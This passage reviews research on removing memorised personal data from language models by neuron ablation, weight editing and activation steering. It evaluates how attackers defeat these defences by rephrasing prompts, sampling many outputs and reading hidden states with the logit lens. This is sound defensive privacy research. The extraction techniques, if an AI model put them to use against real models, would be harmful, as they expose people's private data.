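Researchers have located private data in different layers. In BERT-base, Wu and colleagues found about 80% of the privacy neurons in the deep layers after six passes over the training data. Chen and colleagues found them spread almost evenly across the layers of GPT-Neo, and Eichin and colleagues found that memorisation in Pythia mostly involved the lower layers. Shaaban and Elmahallawy applied one method to two models and found that the location of the selected neurons depended on the dataset. Most were in the first half of the layers for a collection of synthetic texts, and in the second half for court cases. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the models and data, but it means that a developer can't know in advance which layers to search.

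A better test is to disable the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Wu and colleagues did this for the 20 phone numbers. Disabling DEPN's neurons reduced exposure from 15.54 bits to 9.78, while disabling random neurons reduced it to 12.48. Random choice achieved 53% of DEPN's reduction without any measurable rise in perplexity. Attribution clearly helped, but much of DEPN's apparent success came about because almost any disturbance pushes a memorised number down the ranking.

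Shaaban and Elmahallawy use a stricter comparison in their method, JEPA-PRUNE. They fine-tune one copy of a model on the real records and a second copy on the same records with all PII replaced by invented words or placeholders. The second copy shows what the model would learn from the records without the personal details. They then look for neurons that pull the first model's internal representation of a leaked record away from the second model's representation of the placeholder version. To exclude neurons that do this for any text, they score each neuron again while the first model reads the placeholder version and compare the two scores.

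Their random control removed as many neurons as JEPA-PRUNE did, and from the same layers. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B when they removed 1.6% of the neurons:

| Test and data | No edit | Random neurons | JEPA-PRUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right name ranked first of 50, synthetic texts | 40.9% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Right name ranked first of 50, court cases | 48.5% | 40.2% | 26.3% |
| Right name ranked first of 50, Yelp reviews | 55.8% | 49.8% | 43.9% |
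| Names extracted in 10,240 samples, synthetic texts | 474 | 489 | 59 |
| Names extracted in 10,240 samples, court cases | 126 | 80 | 9 |

The extraction figures are good evidence that a careful search finds neurons that matter for names. But in the ranking test, an attacker still did far better than chance (2%) on all three datasets after the edit. On the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, targeting barely helped with the synthetic texts. Random removal cut the attacker's success from 12.0% to 6.0%, while JEPA-PRUNE cut it to 4.7% and did more harm to the model.

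A neuron can also contribute to a memorised text without being specific to it. Chang and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), found that localisation methods could identify neurons that contributed to a memorised text, but that removing those neurons often affected other memorised texts. This could be useful to someone who wants to remove all PII, but it counts against the idea that each secret has its own neurons.

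### What an edit does to the rest of the model

DEPN hardly affected BERT's perplexity, but it seems to do much more damage to newer models. Shaaban and Elmahallawy adapted it to five of them, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and perplexity on unseen text rose at least 26-fold in every case. In one test on Llama-3.2-1B, disabling only about 50 neurons raised perplexity 756-fold. Leakage also fell, but a model this damaged can hardly write a sentence.

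The researchers compared DEPN with their own rival method and kept DEPN's original selection threshold, so a better-tuned version might do less damage. They also note that a few neurons with very large activations can dominate attribution scores. This may explain the damage, if those neurons scored highly for private text only because they matter for all text.

JEPA-PRUNE did less damage, though the amount varied widely. Removing 1.6% of the neurons changed Gemma-2-2B's perplexity by between −14% and +16%, depending on the dataset. The same edit made Llama-3.2-1B's perplexity 5 times higher on court cases and 12 times higher on Yelp reviews.

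One way to limit the damage is to shift the selected neurons' activations instead of setting them to zero. Wu, Dong and colleagues (2024) do this with APNEAP, a successor to DEPN, in *Mitigating Privacy Seesaw in Large Language Models*. They had found that disabling too few neurons could make some untargeted phone numbers easier to extract, while disabling many harmed the model.

APNEAP first uses GPT-4 to write invented examples that resemble the known private texts. It then scores neurons as DEPN does, and keeps those that reach 10% of the top score in at least half of the texts. It edits these neurons with a form of *activation patching*. The developer makes a harmless copy of each private text, for example by replacing a phone number with zeros, and runs both versions through the model. As in activation steering, the developer then adds the average difference in activations as a vector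 during generation. APNEAP multiplies this vector by ten and adds it only in the selected neurons.

In GPT-2, APNEAP lowered the mean exposure of 93 memorised phone numbers from 16.13 to 9.23 bits and raised perplexity only from 8.83 to 8.92. DEPN lowered exposure less, to 11.85 bits, and raised perplexity more, to 9.87. The gap widened as more neurons were edited. With more than 2,500 neurons, setting activations to zero gave a perplexity of 16.74 and an exposure of 8.18 bits, while patching gave a perplexity of 10.20 and an exposure of 2.71 bits.

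Wu, Dong and colleagues retrained a model without any private data, and it had an exposure of 3.44 bits. On this measure, the larger patch protected the numbers as well as retraining without them. Email addresses were harder to protect. The standard version of APNEAP lowered the average score for how highly the model ranked each part of an address from 88.5 to 71.6 out of 100, compared with 39.5 for the retrained model.

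It is not clear that the computed vector deserves the credit. Three students who re-implemented APNEAP for a university course replaced the vector with random noise in the same neurons. On GPT-Neo 1.3B, with 759 selected neurons, they got these results:

| Edit | Fall in average rank score | Fall in exposure | Perplexity (9.61 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed vector | 43.2% | 30.6% | 10.11 |
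| Random noise | 42.9% | 43.6% | 10.37 |

This was a small project with one main model and about 200 email samples. The students measured perplexity on the same samples, including the secrets, so some of the rise may reflect the secrets becoming less probable. Their comparison also can't establish their conclusion that finding the right neurons matters more than choosing the right direction, because they did not try adding noise to randomly chosen neurons.

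They also found 86% of the neurons in layers 2 to 4, whereas Chen and colleagues had found them throughout GPT-Neo. Still, the result is consistent with Wu and colleagues' random control for DEPN. Simply disturbing the model accounts for a good part of what these edits achieve, so anyone who proposes a computed edit should test it against a random one of the same size.

### Other routes to the same data

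Rewording the question undid most of DEPN's benefit. Wu and colleagues chose phone numbers that followed "Contact me at" in the training emails, and measured exposure with that wording and five others:

| Prompt | Exposure before (bits) | Exposure after (bits) | Increase in guesses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact me at | 12.52 | 9.77 | 6.7 times |
| Contact me at : | 11.20 | 9.40 | 3.5 times |
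| Contact me: | 12.50 | 9.68 | 7.1 times |
| Call me at | 12.31 | 11.82 | 1.4 times |
| My phone number is | 13.41 | 12.96 | 1.4 times |
| You can call me at | 13.04 | 12.84 | 1.1 times |

The three prompts that begin with "Contact me" lost between 1.8 and 2.8 bits, and the others lost half a bit or less. The edit seems to have weakened the link between one phrase and the phone numbers, which the model could still produce from other phrases. An attacker could use one of those phrases without knowing about the defence, since "My phone number is" is an obvious prompt to try. Wu and colleagues take the fall for every prompt as a sign that DEPN is robust, but the uneven falls suggest that it is not robust against an attacker.

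The language of the prompt may matter in the same way. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons* (2025) used attribution to look for privacy neurons in several languages, and distinguished neurons that contribute to leaks in all of them from neurons that contribute in only one. A developer who searches only with English prompts could miss neurons that contribute to leaks in other languages.

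Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025), in *PATCH*, try to deal with this by editing the connections that many leaks have in common. They treat the model as a network in which attention heads are nodes, and edges carry information from one node to another. A *circuit* is the part of this network that produces a particular behaviour, in this case outputting PII. Their method has four steps:

1. Take 1,000 passages containing a given type of PII, and make a corrupted copy of each in which another item of the same type replaces the real one. "Mr. John Smith", for instance, becomes "Mr. Heidi Smith".
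2. Run the model on both versions and score each edge by how much it contributes to predicting the real item.
3. Repeat this for names, locations and race, and keep only the edges that are among the top 5% (or 1%) for all three.
4. Set those edges to zero, or to their average value.

The test of PATCH used six small models fine-tuned on court cases. The attack drew 10,000 texts of 256 tokens from each model, starting from an empty prompt and sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step. It was run three times. PII did not count if it also appeared in 50,000 texts generated by the model before fine-tuning. PATCH cut the attack's recall from 8.5% to 1.2% in GPT2-Medium and from about 11% to 1.8% in GPT2-Large, and perplexity rose by no more than about one point in either model. However, the paper's full results list GPT2-Medium's starting recall as 6.97%, which would make the reduction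 83% instead of 86%.

This is a better test than one fixed question per person, and APNEAP did much worse on it. Its recall was 4.5% on GPT2-Medium and 7.1% on GPT2-Large. On Llama-3.2-1B, recall barely changed, from 2.86% before the edit to 2.89% after. The data and types of PII differed from those in APNEAP's own tests, but the gap suggests a large fall in exposure may not prevent many leaks when an attacker samples freely.

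However, Hughes and colleagues did not test PATCH against an attacker who adapts to it. They used the same empty prompts with and without the defence, so the attacker never supplied a name, a true prefix or a prompt designed to get around the edit. The results show that the model outputs less PII from empty prompts, but not how much it would reveal when asked about a particular person.

There is also reason to expect other routes to the private data, because PATCH removes only the edges that all three types of PII share. In GPT2-Medium, the high-scoring edges for names and locations overlapped by just 23%, so many edges that matter for names stay in place. Hughes and colleagues also report that the circuits accounted for over 75% of the behaviour, so some of it may come from outside them. A fair test of PATCH would have to search for prompts that still extract private data after the edit.

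Shaaban and Elmahallawy guided JEPA-PRUNE with leaked names, and it left other kinds of data largely exposed. In one version of the test on Llama-3.2-1B, it cut the attacker's success rate from 12.0% to 5.3% for people's names, but only from 15.5% to 13.3% for locations and from 33.9% to 33.6% for organisations. A developer would need known leaks of every type of data they want to protect.

An attacker may also learn something private without extracting any text. *Membership inference* means deciding whether a given record was in the training data, which could reveal that someone was a patient at a particular clinic. On the unedited Gemma-2-2B, an attack correctly identified 44.7% of the synthetic training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It still identified 9.5% after JEPA-PRUNE removed 1.6% of the neurons, compared with 23.4% after random removal, so targeting helped here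 too.

None of these evaluations gave an attacker access to the edited weights. Hughes and colleagues assume that the attacker has only black-box access, and Shaaban and Elmahallawy exclude white-box attacks. Anyone who downloads an edited model can fine-tune it or store its weights at lower precision, and Shaaban and Elmahallawy warn that either step may make the data resurface.

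## Rewriting weights so that a known text is no longer produced

Switching a neuron off removes everything it adds to the residual stream, even on text the developer wants to keep. A developer can instead change only the neuron's output vector, v, so that the neuron still responds to the same inputs but makes different tokens more likely.

These edits usually start from a known text, made up of a prefix (such as the opening of an email) and the private continuation the model produces after it. An edit *suppresses* the continuation if the model no longer produces it after that prefix. It *deletes* the information if nobody can extract it with any prompt or by inspecting the model's weights and activations. Suppression is much easier to achieve and to test. After DEPN's edit, for example, phone numbers became harder to extract with the prompt "Contact me at" but hardly harder with "My phone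 number is".

### "Deleted" facts that attackers recovered

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?*, tried to delete sensitive information and tested the deletion against attackers who had the edited weights. They count a secret as leaked if it is among the B candidates an attacker extracts, for three reasons. An attacker may be able to check each candidate, for example by trying passwords on an account. An attacker may also act on all the candidates without knowing which is right, for example by harassing a person at several possible email addresses. Finally, the person concerned or a regulator may test the model, and someone who asked a company to remove their work address won't be satisfied if it still appears in a list of ten candidates.

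Patil and colleagues edited GPT-J to remove one public fact at a time. Each fact had a single-token answer, such as "Spain", which the model knew before the edit. The main editing method, ROME, changed the weights of one MLP layer to make the model answer "dummy". The edits worked by the usual standards, achieving over 90% of the intended change in probability and reducing accuracy on randomly chosen other facts by less than one percentage point.

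The researchers then attacked the edited models with B = 20, in two main ways:

- *Reading the hidden states.* The attacker takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and multiplies it by the matrix that the model normally applies only after the last layer. This technique, called the *logit lens*, ranks the possible next tokens as if the model ended at that layer. The "deleted" answer often ranked high in the middle of the model and disappeared only near the end. The best version of the attack looked for tokens whose probability rose sharply from one layer to the next, and it recovered 38% of the answers. With a single candidate it still recovered 18%.
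- *Rephrasing the question.* This attacker sees only text. Another model wrote four paraphrases of each question, and the attacker sampled five answers to each. This recovered 29%.

Some of these successes may be lucky guesses. A question about a country has fewer than 200 possible answers, so a list of 20 likely ones will sometimes include the right one. Guessing would work far less often for a phone number. But some edits did much worse. MEMIT, a relative of ROME that spreads the change over several layers, left 89% of the answers recoverable from hidden states on a second set of questions.

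Patil and colleagues also tried to build better defences. Their most successful one extends the edit to the intermediate layers and makes the logit lens distribution there as flat as possible, so that no token stands out. With ROME, this defence cut recovery from hidden states from 38% to 2.4%. Accuracy on closely related facts fell by 6.3 points, compared with 3.8 for the simple edit. With MEMIT, however, recovery was still 39%, and the rephrasing attack succeeded 28% of the time against the ROME version.

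Another defence pushed the answer out of the top-ranked tokens at each layer. It worked mostly against the attack it was designed to stop, which collected top-ranked tokens and then recovered only 4.4% of the answers. The attack that looked for sudden rises in probability still recovered 20%.

Patil and colleagues tried to defend against rephrasing by adding five paraphrases of each question to the edit. This protected the answer against those exact wordings but did not help against new ones, which extracted it 29% of the time, compared with 23% when the same kind of edit covered only the original question. A more forceful edit lowered the rate but cut accuracy on closely related facts by 27.8 points.

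### Swapping private data for a dummy

*Private Memorization Editing* (Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues, 2025) works with actual PII. Its method, PME, takes training passages that make the model output someone's data and edits the weights so that the model outputs a dummy such as "mail@domain.com" instead.

PME treats an MLP's output weights as a lookup table. The neurons' activations at the end of a prompt are the *key*, and the vector that the MLP then adds to the residual stream is the *value*. The edit assigns new values to the keys of the private prompts:

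1. Gradient descent adjusts the vector after the last layer until the dummy becomes the most probable output.
2. PME divides the new vector among the layers. It measures how far the running total of MLP outputs at each layer points in the direction of the original final vector, and scales these measurements so that they add up to 1. A layer with a share of 0.05 gets 5% of the new vector as its new value.
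3. For each layer, one formula gives the change to the output weights:

change = (V* − V₀)K*ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K*K*ᵀ)⁻¹

K* contains the keys of the private prompts, V₀ contains their current values, and V* contains their new values. K₀ contains keys from a random sample of Wikipedia text. The inverse term keeps the change small for keys that are common in ordinary text.

PME changes every layer, because Ruzzetti and colleagues accept earlier evidence that locating information in a model doesn't help with editing it. The method therefore does not depend on the first premise of neuron editing, that private data is stored in a few components.

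PME was tested on GPT-J and two smaller models with email addresses, phone numbers and web addresses from the training data. One kind of attack used the true prefix, cut to 50, 100 or 200 tokens, and another used four short prompts containing only a name. The developer's edit used only the 200-token prefixes. On GPT-J, leaks from true prefixes fell from 2,655 to 5 and leaks from names fell from 114 to 0, while the model's scores on general tests hardly changed. The paper's detailed counts add up to 2,179 leaks before the edit, not 2,655. The difference equals the 476 email addresses that leaked with 100-token prefixes, so the total probably includes them twice. With either total, leaks from true prefixes fell by over 99%.

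The shorter prefixes and the names make this a better test than repeating the prompts used in the edit, as the results for a rival method, GRACE, show. GRACE leaves the weights unchanged and corrects one layer's output when a prompt matches one used in the edit. It cut the number of leaked email addresses from 537 to 7 with 200-token prefixes, but only from 353 to 313 with 50-token prefixes. PME cut the number to one with 50-token prefixes.

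But Ruzzetti and colleagues tested the edited models only with greedy decoding, so they would have missed any real address that was now the model's second choice after the dummy. They tried beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once, only on the unedited GPT-J, where it made little difference (515 addresses against 537 for 200-token prefixes). They leave repeated queries for the same item to future work.

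*Protecting the Privacy in Velvet with Model Editing* (Xompero, Ruzzetti and colleagues, 2025) applied PME to Velvet-2B, an Italian and English model, to protect email addresses in Italian web pages. Attacks became notably less accurate, but this test also relied on true prefixes and greedy decoding.

### Lowering a token's rank

PME needs a replacement for the secret, whereas *REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2025) only pushes the secret down the model's ranking of possible next tokens. It targets the two rarest tokens in a secret such as an email address, because blocking even one token prevents an exact copy and rare tokens are seldom needed in other text.

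REVS goes through the layers in order and selects neurons that are strongly active and whose output vectors favour the target token. It multiplies each vector by the model's output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. It lowers the target's score until the token drops to a chosen range of ranks, then converts the scores back into an output vector. It edits more neurons until the token also ranks low in the layer's total output.

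The attacks in *REVS*, like those of Patil and colleagues, look inside the model. One reads the ranking at each layer with the logit lens, another looks for large changes between layers, and a third randomly changes the prompt before reading the layers. All three use k = 100, whereas Patil and colleagues' attack on top-ranked tokens took four from each layer. On Llama-3-8B, with email addresses, web addresses and invented social security numbers, REVS resisted these attacks better than the other editing methods tested.

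This is a demanding test of whether the edited tokens still show up in the activations, but it is weaker evidence of how well REVS resists an attacker who samples many outputs. REVS also edits only some of the secret's tokens, so an attacker who guesses those may be able to get the model to complete the rest.

### Output Vector Editing

In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) aim only to suppress a known continuation after a known prefix. Their method, OVE, calculates the change to an output vector directly instead of searching for it step by step.

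OVE asks for a change δ in the score that a neuron's output vector gives to one token, and for no change in any other token's score. Usually no vector can do this exactly. In OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data, an output vector has 4,096 numbers but has to produce scores for about 50,000 tokens. OVE therefore uses least squares, which finds the change that brings the full list of scores as close as possible to the requested one:

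change in v = δ(UUᵀ)⁻¹u

Here U is the model's output matrix and u is its column for the target token.

Hakimi and colleagues try to replace the neuron's push towards the token with a push away from it that is 20 times as strong. The edit achieves a fraction c of this change, and c depends only on the token. The original push is therefore multiplied by 1 − 21c. If c is 0.2, the neuron pushes the token down 3.2 times as strongly as it once pushed it up. If c is 0.02, it still pushes the token up, at 58% of its former strength. The experiments fit this calculation. When OVE edited one position in each text, all 28 texts with a typical c below 0.05 remained recoverable, compared with 43% of the texts where c was at least 0.2.

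The position of the edit in the text therefore matters a great deal. A model writes one token at a time, so blocking a single token can change everything after it. Hakimi and colleagues compared three rules for choosing the token, with at most five changes to output vectors per text. Editing the first token that was not punctuation or a common word left 64% of the texts recoverable. Editing the rarest token left 81%, because rare tokens tend to have a low c. Editing the token with the most expected suppression relative to the size of the weight change left 50%.

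The stronger version, OVE-MA, applies this last rule repeatedly. It edits the best position, rescores the remaining positions on the edited model, and continues until it reaches its limit on changes, normally five.

### A ranking that reversed with more outputs

The main test used 634 continuations, each 20 tokens long, from books and web pages in OLMo-7B's training data. Hakimi and colleagues selected them from 6,831 candidates that the model seemed to know when it saw the correct preceding text at every step. The model reproduced only these 634 when it had to write the continuation by itself.

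After each edit, they gave the model the original prefix and generated 21 outputs: one by greedy decoding, five by beam search and 15 by sampling at three settings. They counted a text as recovered if any output was a close copy. A copy that was perfect except for one wrong token in the middle still counted.

| Edit | Recoverable with greedy decoding | Recoverable with 21 outputs | Average changes to output vectors |
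|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons switched off, one position | 68.61% | 86.91% | 2.81 |
| OVE, one position | 41.01% | 63.56% | 2.81 |
| OVE-MA, up to 5 changes | 14.51% | 24.45% | 4.99 |
| OVE-MA, up to 20 changes | 1.10% | 2.05% | 19.41 |
| REVS | 12.62% | 32.02% | 376.01 |

Switching neurons off and applying OVE at one position targeted the same neurons, so the difference in their results comes from rewriting the output vectors instead of removing them. Rewriting the same number of random neurons left 99.84% of the texts recoverable, so the choice of neurons also mattered. In DEPN's test, random neurons achieved about half the benefit, but that edit disabled 200 neurons, while this one changed about three.

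With greedy decoding, REVS leaves 80 texts recoverable and the five-change version of OVE-MA leaves 92, a difference that could easily be chance. With 21 outputs, REVS leaves 203 and OVE-MA leaves 155. This difference is probably not chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 12.2 percentage points. A developer who tested only with greedy decoding would have had a weak reason to choose REVS, even though it leaked more with 21 outputs.

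Hayes and colleagues had found the same kind of reversal between two unedited models, and here it affects which defence to choose. Greedy decoding missed 123 recoverable texts after REVS but only 63 after OVE-MA, possibly because REVS often moved the right token just below first place, where sampling can still select it.

The comparison may be unfair to REVS. Hakimi and colleagues adapted it to edit one token, at the first suitable position, whereas the original edits two rare ones. They also used 240 of the 634 texts while developing OVE. These choices could affect which method performs better, but not the finding that greedy decoding missed much more leakage in one edited model than in the other.

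Counting close copies is also an imperfect way to measure PII leakage. When OVE edited only the best-scoring position, 50% of the texts were recoverable as close copies but only 5% were recoverable exactly. This difference hardly matters for a novel, but a phone number with one wrong digit is wrong. However, an attacker who suspects that one digit of a ten-digit number is wrong has only 90 alternatives to try.

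### Side effects and other models

Allowing 20 changes instead of five cut OVE-MA's recovery rate to 2.05%, or 13 of the 634 texts. Hakimi and colleagues also tested the edits on other passages, in which the unedited model had correctly predicted one of the edited tokens. The model got 19% of these wrong after the five-change edit and 53% wrong after the 20-change edit. With REVS, it got 4% wrong.

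Even with 20 changes, accuracy on three standard question-answering and reasoning tests fell by less than 0.6 points, because those tests seldom depend on the tokens that an edit has damaged. If one of those tokens were part of a common surname, the model might misspell that name in many unrelated texts while its benchmark scores stayed the same.

In the earlier tests, the researchers restored the original weights after each text. A company that received deletion requests over several months would have to keep its earlier edits, so they also applied 100 edits one after another, in three different orders. The model's perplexity before any edits was 16.59.

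| Method | Rise in perplexity after 50 edits | Rise after 100 edits | Texts recoverable after 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVE-MA, up to 5 changes | 1.30 | 52.88 | 3.7% |
| OVE-MA, up to 20 changes | 3.21 | 255.17 | 0.3% |
| REVS | 0.98 | 2.10 | 26.0% |

These are averages, and OVE-MA's results varied widely with the order of the edits. With up to five changes per text, the same 100 edits gave a final perplexity of 18 in one order and 124 in another. With up to 20 changes per text, the range was 25 to 764. The very low recovery rates after 100 edits are therefore partly due to damage that makes the model worse at producing any text, including text it has memorized. PME changed hundreds of items in GPT-J in a single batch with almost no rise in perplexity, but Ruzzetti and colleagues say that the effects of editing in sequence need more study.

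OVE-MA's advantage over REVS did not carry over to the three other models. These are the shares of texts recoverable with 21 outputs:

| Model | OVE-MA, up to 5 changes | OVE-MA, up to 20 changes | REVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 24.45% | 2.05% | 32.02% |
| OLMo-1B | 90.24% | 84.39% | 36.10% |
| SmolLM-360M | 72.67% | 65.33% | 14.00% |
| Llama2-7B | 57.67% | 18.00% | 14.00% |

On OLMo-1B, five changes had almost no effect. REVS did better on all three models, but it badly damaged Llama2-7B, where a typical single edit raised perplexity about 2.4-fold and lowered accuracy on one question-answering test by 8.8 points. Some of the REVS settings were meant for a larger vocabulary than Llama2-7B has. With adjusted settings, REVS did somewhat less damage and left 21% of the texts recoverable. Developers can't use results from one model to predict results on another, even within the same family.

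### How much 21 outputs can show

An attacker with thousands of outputs could recover many texts that pass this test. Only 15 of the 21 outputs are random samples. If none of the 15 reproduces a text, and the three sampling settings are treated alike, a tester can be 95% confident only that the model produces the text in less than about 18% of samples. An attacker who draws 1,000 outputs has a 95% chance of recovering any given text that the model produces in 0.3% of samples. A text produced at a rate between 0.3% and 18% can therefore pass the test and still be easy for this attacker to recover.

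Hakimi and colleagues found some direct evidence of this when they increased the number of outputs from 21 to 76 for 100 of the texts. For REVS, recovery rose from 28% to 42%, so 14 of the 72 texts that had seemed safe were recovered. For OVE-MA, it rose from 25% to 29% with up to five changes, and from 1% to 2% with up to 20. The larger OVE-MA edit held up best, but 76 outputs is far fewer than the 200,000 that Keum and colleagues drew from each model.

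Hakimi and colleagues claim that reproduction fell under the conditions they tested, not that the underlying information was removed. They write that failing to recover a text with a finite set of decoding methods does not prove it is unrecoverable, since different prompts or a more extensive search might succeed. All of their recovery tests began with the original prefix, so they did not try the rephrasing that defeated Patil and colleagues' edits.

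An attacker who holds the weights can also work out what an edit removed by comparing the edited weights with the originals. Even without the originals, OVE-MA seems vulnerable to the logit lens. With a budget of five, 91% of its changes to OLMo-7B were in the last eight of the model's 32 layers, and 44% were in the last layer alone. Patil and colleagues found "deleted" answers in the middle and later layers of GPT-J, although the model no longer output them. An edit that acts mainly at the end of the model leaves most of the earlier layers unchanged, so an attacker can read the residual stream there before it reaches the edited neurons.

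## Steering activations away from personal data

Editing changes a model's weights, so every downloaded copy includes the edit. Activation steering does not change them, so anyone with a copy can run the model without steering and get the same leaks as before. Steering can therefore protect only a model that people use through the operator's servers. The most important attackers to test against see only outputs, but they may collect a great many and may know that the operator steers the model.

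### Finding and applying a steering vector

Steering requires a direction and a strength. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes the direction as a vector of length 1 and the strength as a number that multiplies it:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer, v is the direction and α is the strength. If v points towards outputs that contain email addresses, a negative α should make such outputs less likely. Developers find v in three main ways:

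- *Difference of means.* The developer subtracts the average activations for one set of examples from those for another. If the averages are (3, 1) for text with addresses and (1, 1) for text without, the difference is (2, 0), so only the first number matters. *SALT* (2025) builds a vector from examples in which a model did or did not reveal private details in its reasoning.
- *A trained probe.* A probe is a simple classifier that reads activations and predicts which set an example came from. It learns a weight for each number in the activations, and the list of weights serves as v.
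- *Gradient optimisation.* The developer starts with a random vector, adds it to the activations, and adjusts it step by step so that the desired output becomes more probable.

The first two methods find differences in the model's activations between the two sets of text, and these differences may not be what makes the model write an address. Gradient optimisation works directly on the output, but it needs examples of the target output.

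### How PrivacyScalpel works

PrivacyScalpel, the method that Frikha and colleagues used to reduce Enron leakage from 5.15% to 0.0%, has three steps.

*Choosing a layer.* A probe was trained at each of Gemma2-2b's 26 layers to distinguish passages that contain an email address from passages that do not. Layer 9 was the most accurate, at 94.7%, but layer 5 reached 94.5% and the worst layer 91.5%, so the results gave little reason to prefer one layer. Each probe also read an average over a whole passage, so it learned to recognise text that already contains an address rather than to recognise when the model is about to write one.

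Frikha and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on about a billion tokens of general text. At each token, it keeps the 512 largest of its 65,536 features, sets the others to zero, and converts the result back into an ordinary activation vector. This conversion loses some information, so they checked whether it affected leakage by itself. It did not at layer 9, but at layer 20 the conversion alone cut leakage from 5.15% to 3.27%. They take this as a sign that PII features are less prominent at layer 20, but it could also mean that imprecise activations interfere with recall.

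*Changing the features.* Ablation sets selected features to zero. Frikha and colleagues selected the features with the highest activations, measured from the start of an email address, in 1,538 Enron passages. Steering shifts the features along a vector from a probe or a difference of means, but leaves inactive features at zero. Both methods act only on the newest token at each step of generation.

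The table shows some of the results for Gemma2-2b. Accuracy is the average over three question-answering tests.

| Intervention | Setting | Prompts that leaked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.15% | 58.52% |
| Ablation | 100 features | 3.72% | 58.54% |
| Ablation | 1,000 features | 0.03% | 58.25% |
| Steering, probe on selected features | α = −200 | 0.22% | 58.51% |
| Steering, probe on selected features | α = −300 | 0.0% | 58.19% |
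| Steering, difference of means | α = −200 | 0.0% | 56.60% |
| Steering, difference of means | α = −300 | 0.0% | 53.83% |

The best version lost only a third of a percentage point in accuracy. On Llama2-7b, steering with a probe reduced leakage from 2.92% to 0.0% and lowered accuracy by about half a point.

Frikha and colleagues also tried the same interventions directly on the activations, without the autoencoder. Ablation then reduced accuracy more. Gemma2-2b's accuracy was 55.40% after they removed 2,000 components, compared with 58.05% after they removed 2,000 autoencoder features. With difference of means at α = −200, leakage was 0.0% with or without the autoencoder, but accuracy was higher without it (57.25%). The autoencoder seems to help some interventions and not others.

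A vector that suppresses email addresses in general could stop a customer-service model from giving out the company's support address. The accuracy tests also miss this likely side effect, because they cover science and everyday reasoning.

### What a zero on 13,200 prompts leaves untested

Frikha and colleagues removed passages containing the tested addresses from the data they used to develop the defence, so their result supports the idea that steering can protect people whose details the defender doesn't have.

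But all 13,200 prompts used the same four templates: the Karen Arnold sentence, a "name, email" form and two fragments of an email header. The leakage rate is the share of prompts that produced the right address, which suggests that the model generated one output per prompt. Frikha and colleagues don't state the decoding method. They also report results for every steering strength on the same prompts and mention no separate set for choosing a strength. A developer who picks the first strength that reaches zero leakage on one set of prompts will probably see some leakage on a new set.

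A measured leak rate of zero can miss a large remaining risk. In the earlier example of an eight-token address, each token has a probability of 0.8 and the whole address about 17%. Suppose steering lowers only the first token's score by 3. This divides the token's odds by about 20 and reduces its probability to about 0.17. The address still appears in about 3.5% of samples, and an attacker who draws 256 outputs will almost certainly see it. If steering has the same effect on all eight tokens, the address appears in less than one sample in a million. Greedy decoding would show no leak in either case, as long as another token now ranks first.

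PrivacyScalpel steers at every step of generation, so it may be closer to the second case, but nobody can tell without the token probabilities or repeated samples. In PII-Scope, Nakka and colleagues, including several of the PrivacyScalpel researchers, had already found far more leakage with many queries than with one. The choice of prompts can matter even more than their number. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, the most productive extraction method found over ten times as many different items as a bare prefix did on one measure of memorisation.

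### Almost any strong push reduces recall

PrivacyScalpel's ablation worked nearly as well when Frikha and colleagues chose features using only 1% of the examples, or about 15 passages. Removing 1,000 features then left leakage at 0.05%, compared with 0.03% with the full set. The features for email addresses may be very easy to find, or removing the chosen features may reduce leakage by disrupting the model in general. The method selects features that are strongly active near addresses without checking whether they are just as active elsewhere, so some of them may be important for all text. A comparison with randomly chosen features would help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper does not include one.

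Steering with random features can reduce verbatim recall. In *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025) prompted Gemma-2-9B-IT for the opening lines of 40 well-known novels. They ran 100 experiments, each steering a randomly chosen feature in one of three layers at a strength between −100 and 100, and measured how much of the true opening appeared in the answer in the right order. Recall dropped sharply at strengths above 50 or below −50, whichever layer they steered. They found no particular feature responsible and concluded that any perturbation reduces memorisation.

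The cost was high. They also asked the model to paraphrase sentences and scored its answers against human paraphrases:

| Steered layer | BERTScore (similarity in meaning) | METEOR (overlap in wording) | Perplexity compared with no steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.42 | 33.61 | 1.0 times |
| 31 | 50.29 | 21.93 | 1.8 times |
| 20 | 46.04 | 17.63 | 1.8 times |
| 9 | 42.18 | 13.94 | 2.2 times |

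Even at layer 31, where steering did the least harm of the three layers, the wording score fell by about a third. Some steered models wrote about cats, imitated Shakespeare or repeated the word "things" instead of reciting the opening of *Harry Potter*. A low recall score from a model that writes nonsense is little evidence of whether it would protect a phone number. The experiment included no PII and took one answer per setting.

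Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, compared steering away from PII with steering in random directions. They fine-tuned three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on invented clinical notes that ended with a patient's name, ID, phone number and email address. They trained autoencoders at three layers of each model and used four types of data, which gave 36 cases. In each case, they chose the feature whose suppression made the private text least probable. They then pushed the activations against that feature and, separately, in random directions with equal strength.

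Steering looked successful in 17 of the 36 cases by the usual measure, a fall in the log-probability of the private text. Only one case, names at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, also moved the private tokens well down the model's ranking and, on both measures, had at least five times the effect of a push in a random direction. In that case, the chosen feature had almost 2,000 times the effect of a random push, and accuracy on three knowledge tests changed by at most one point. Accuracy fell by 12 to 34 points in two of the cases that failed. At one layer of Gemma-2-9B, random pushes suppressed all four types of data more than the chosen features did.

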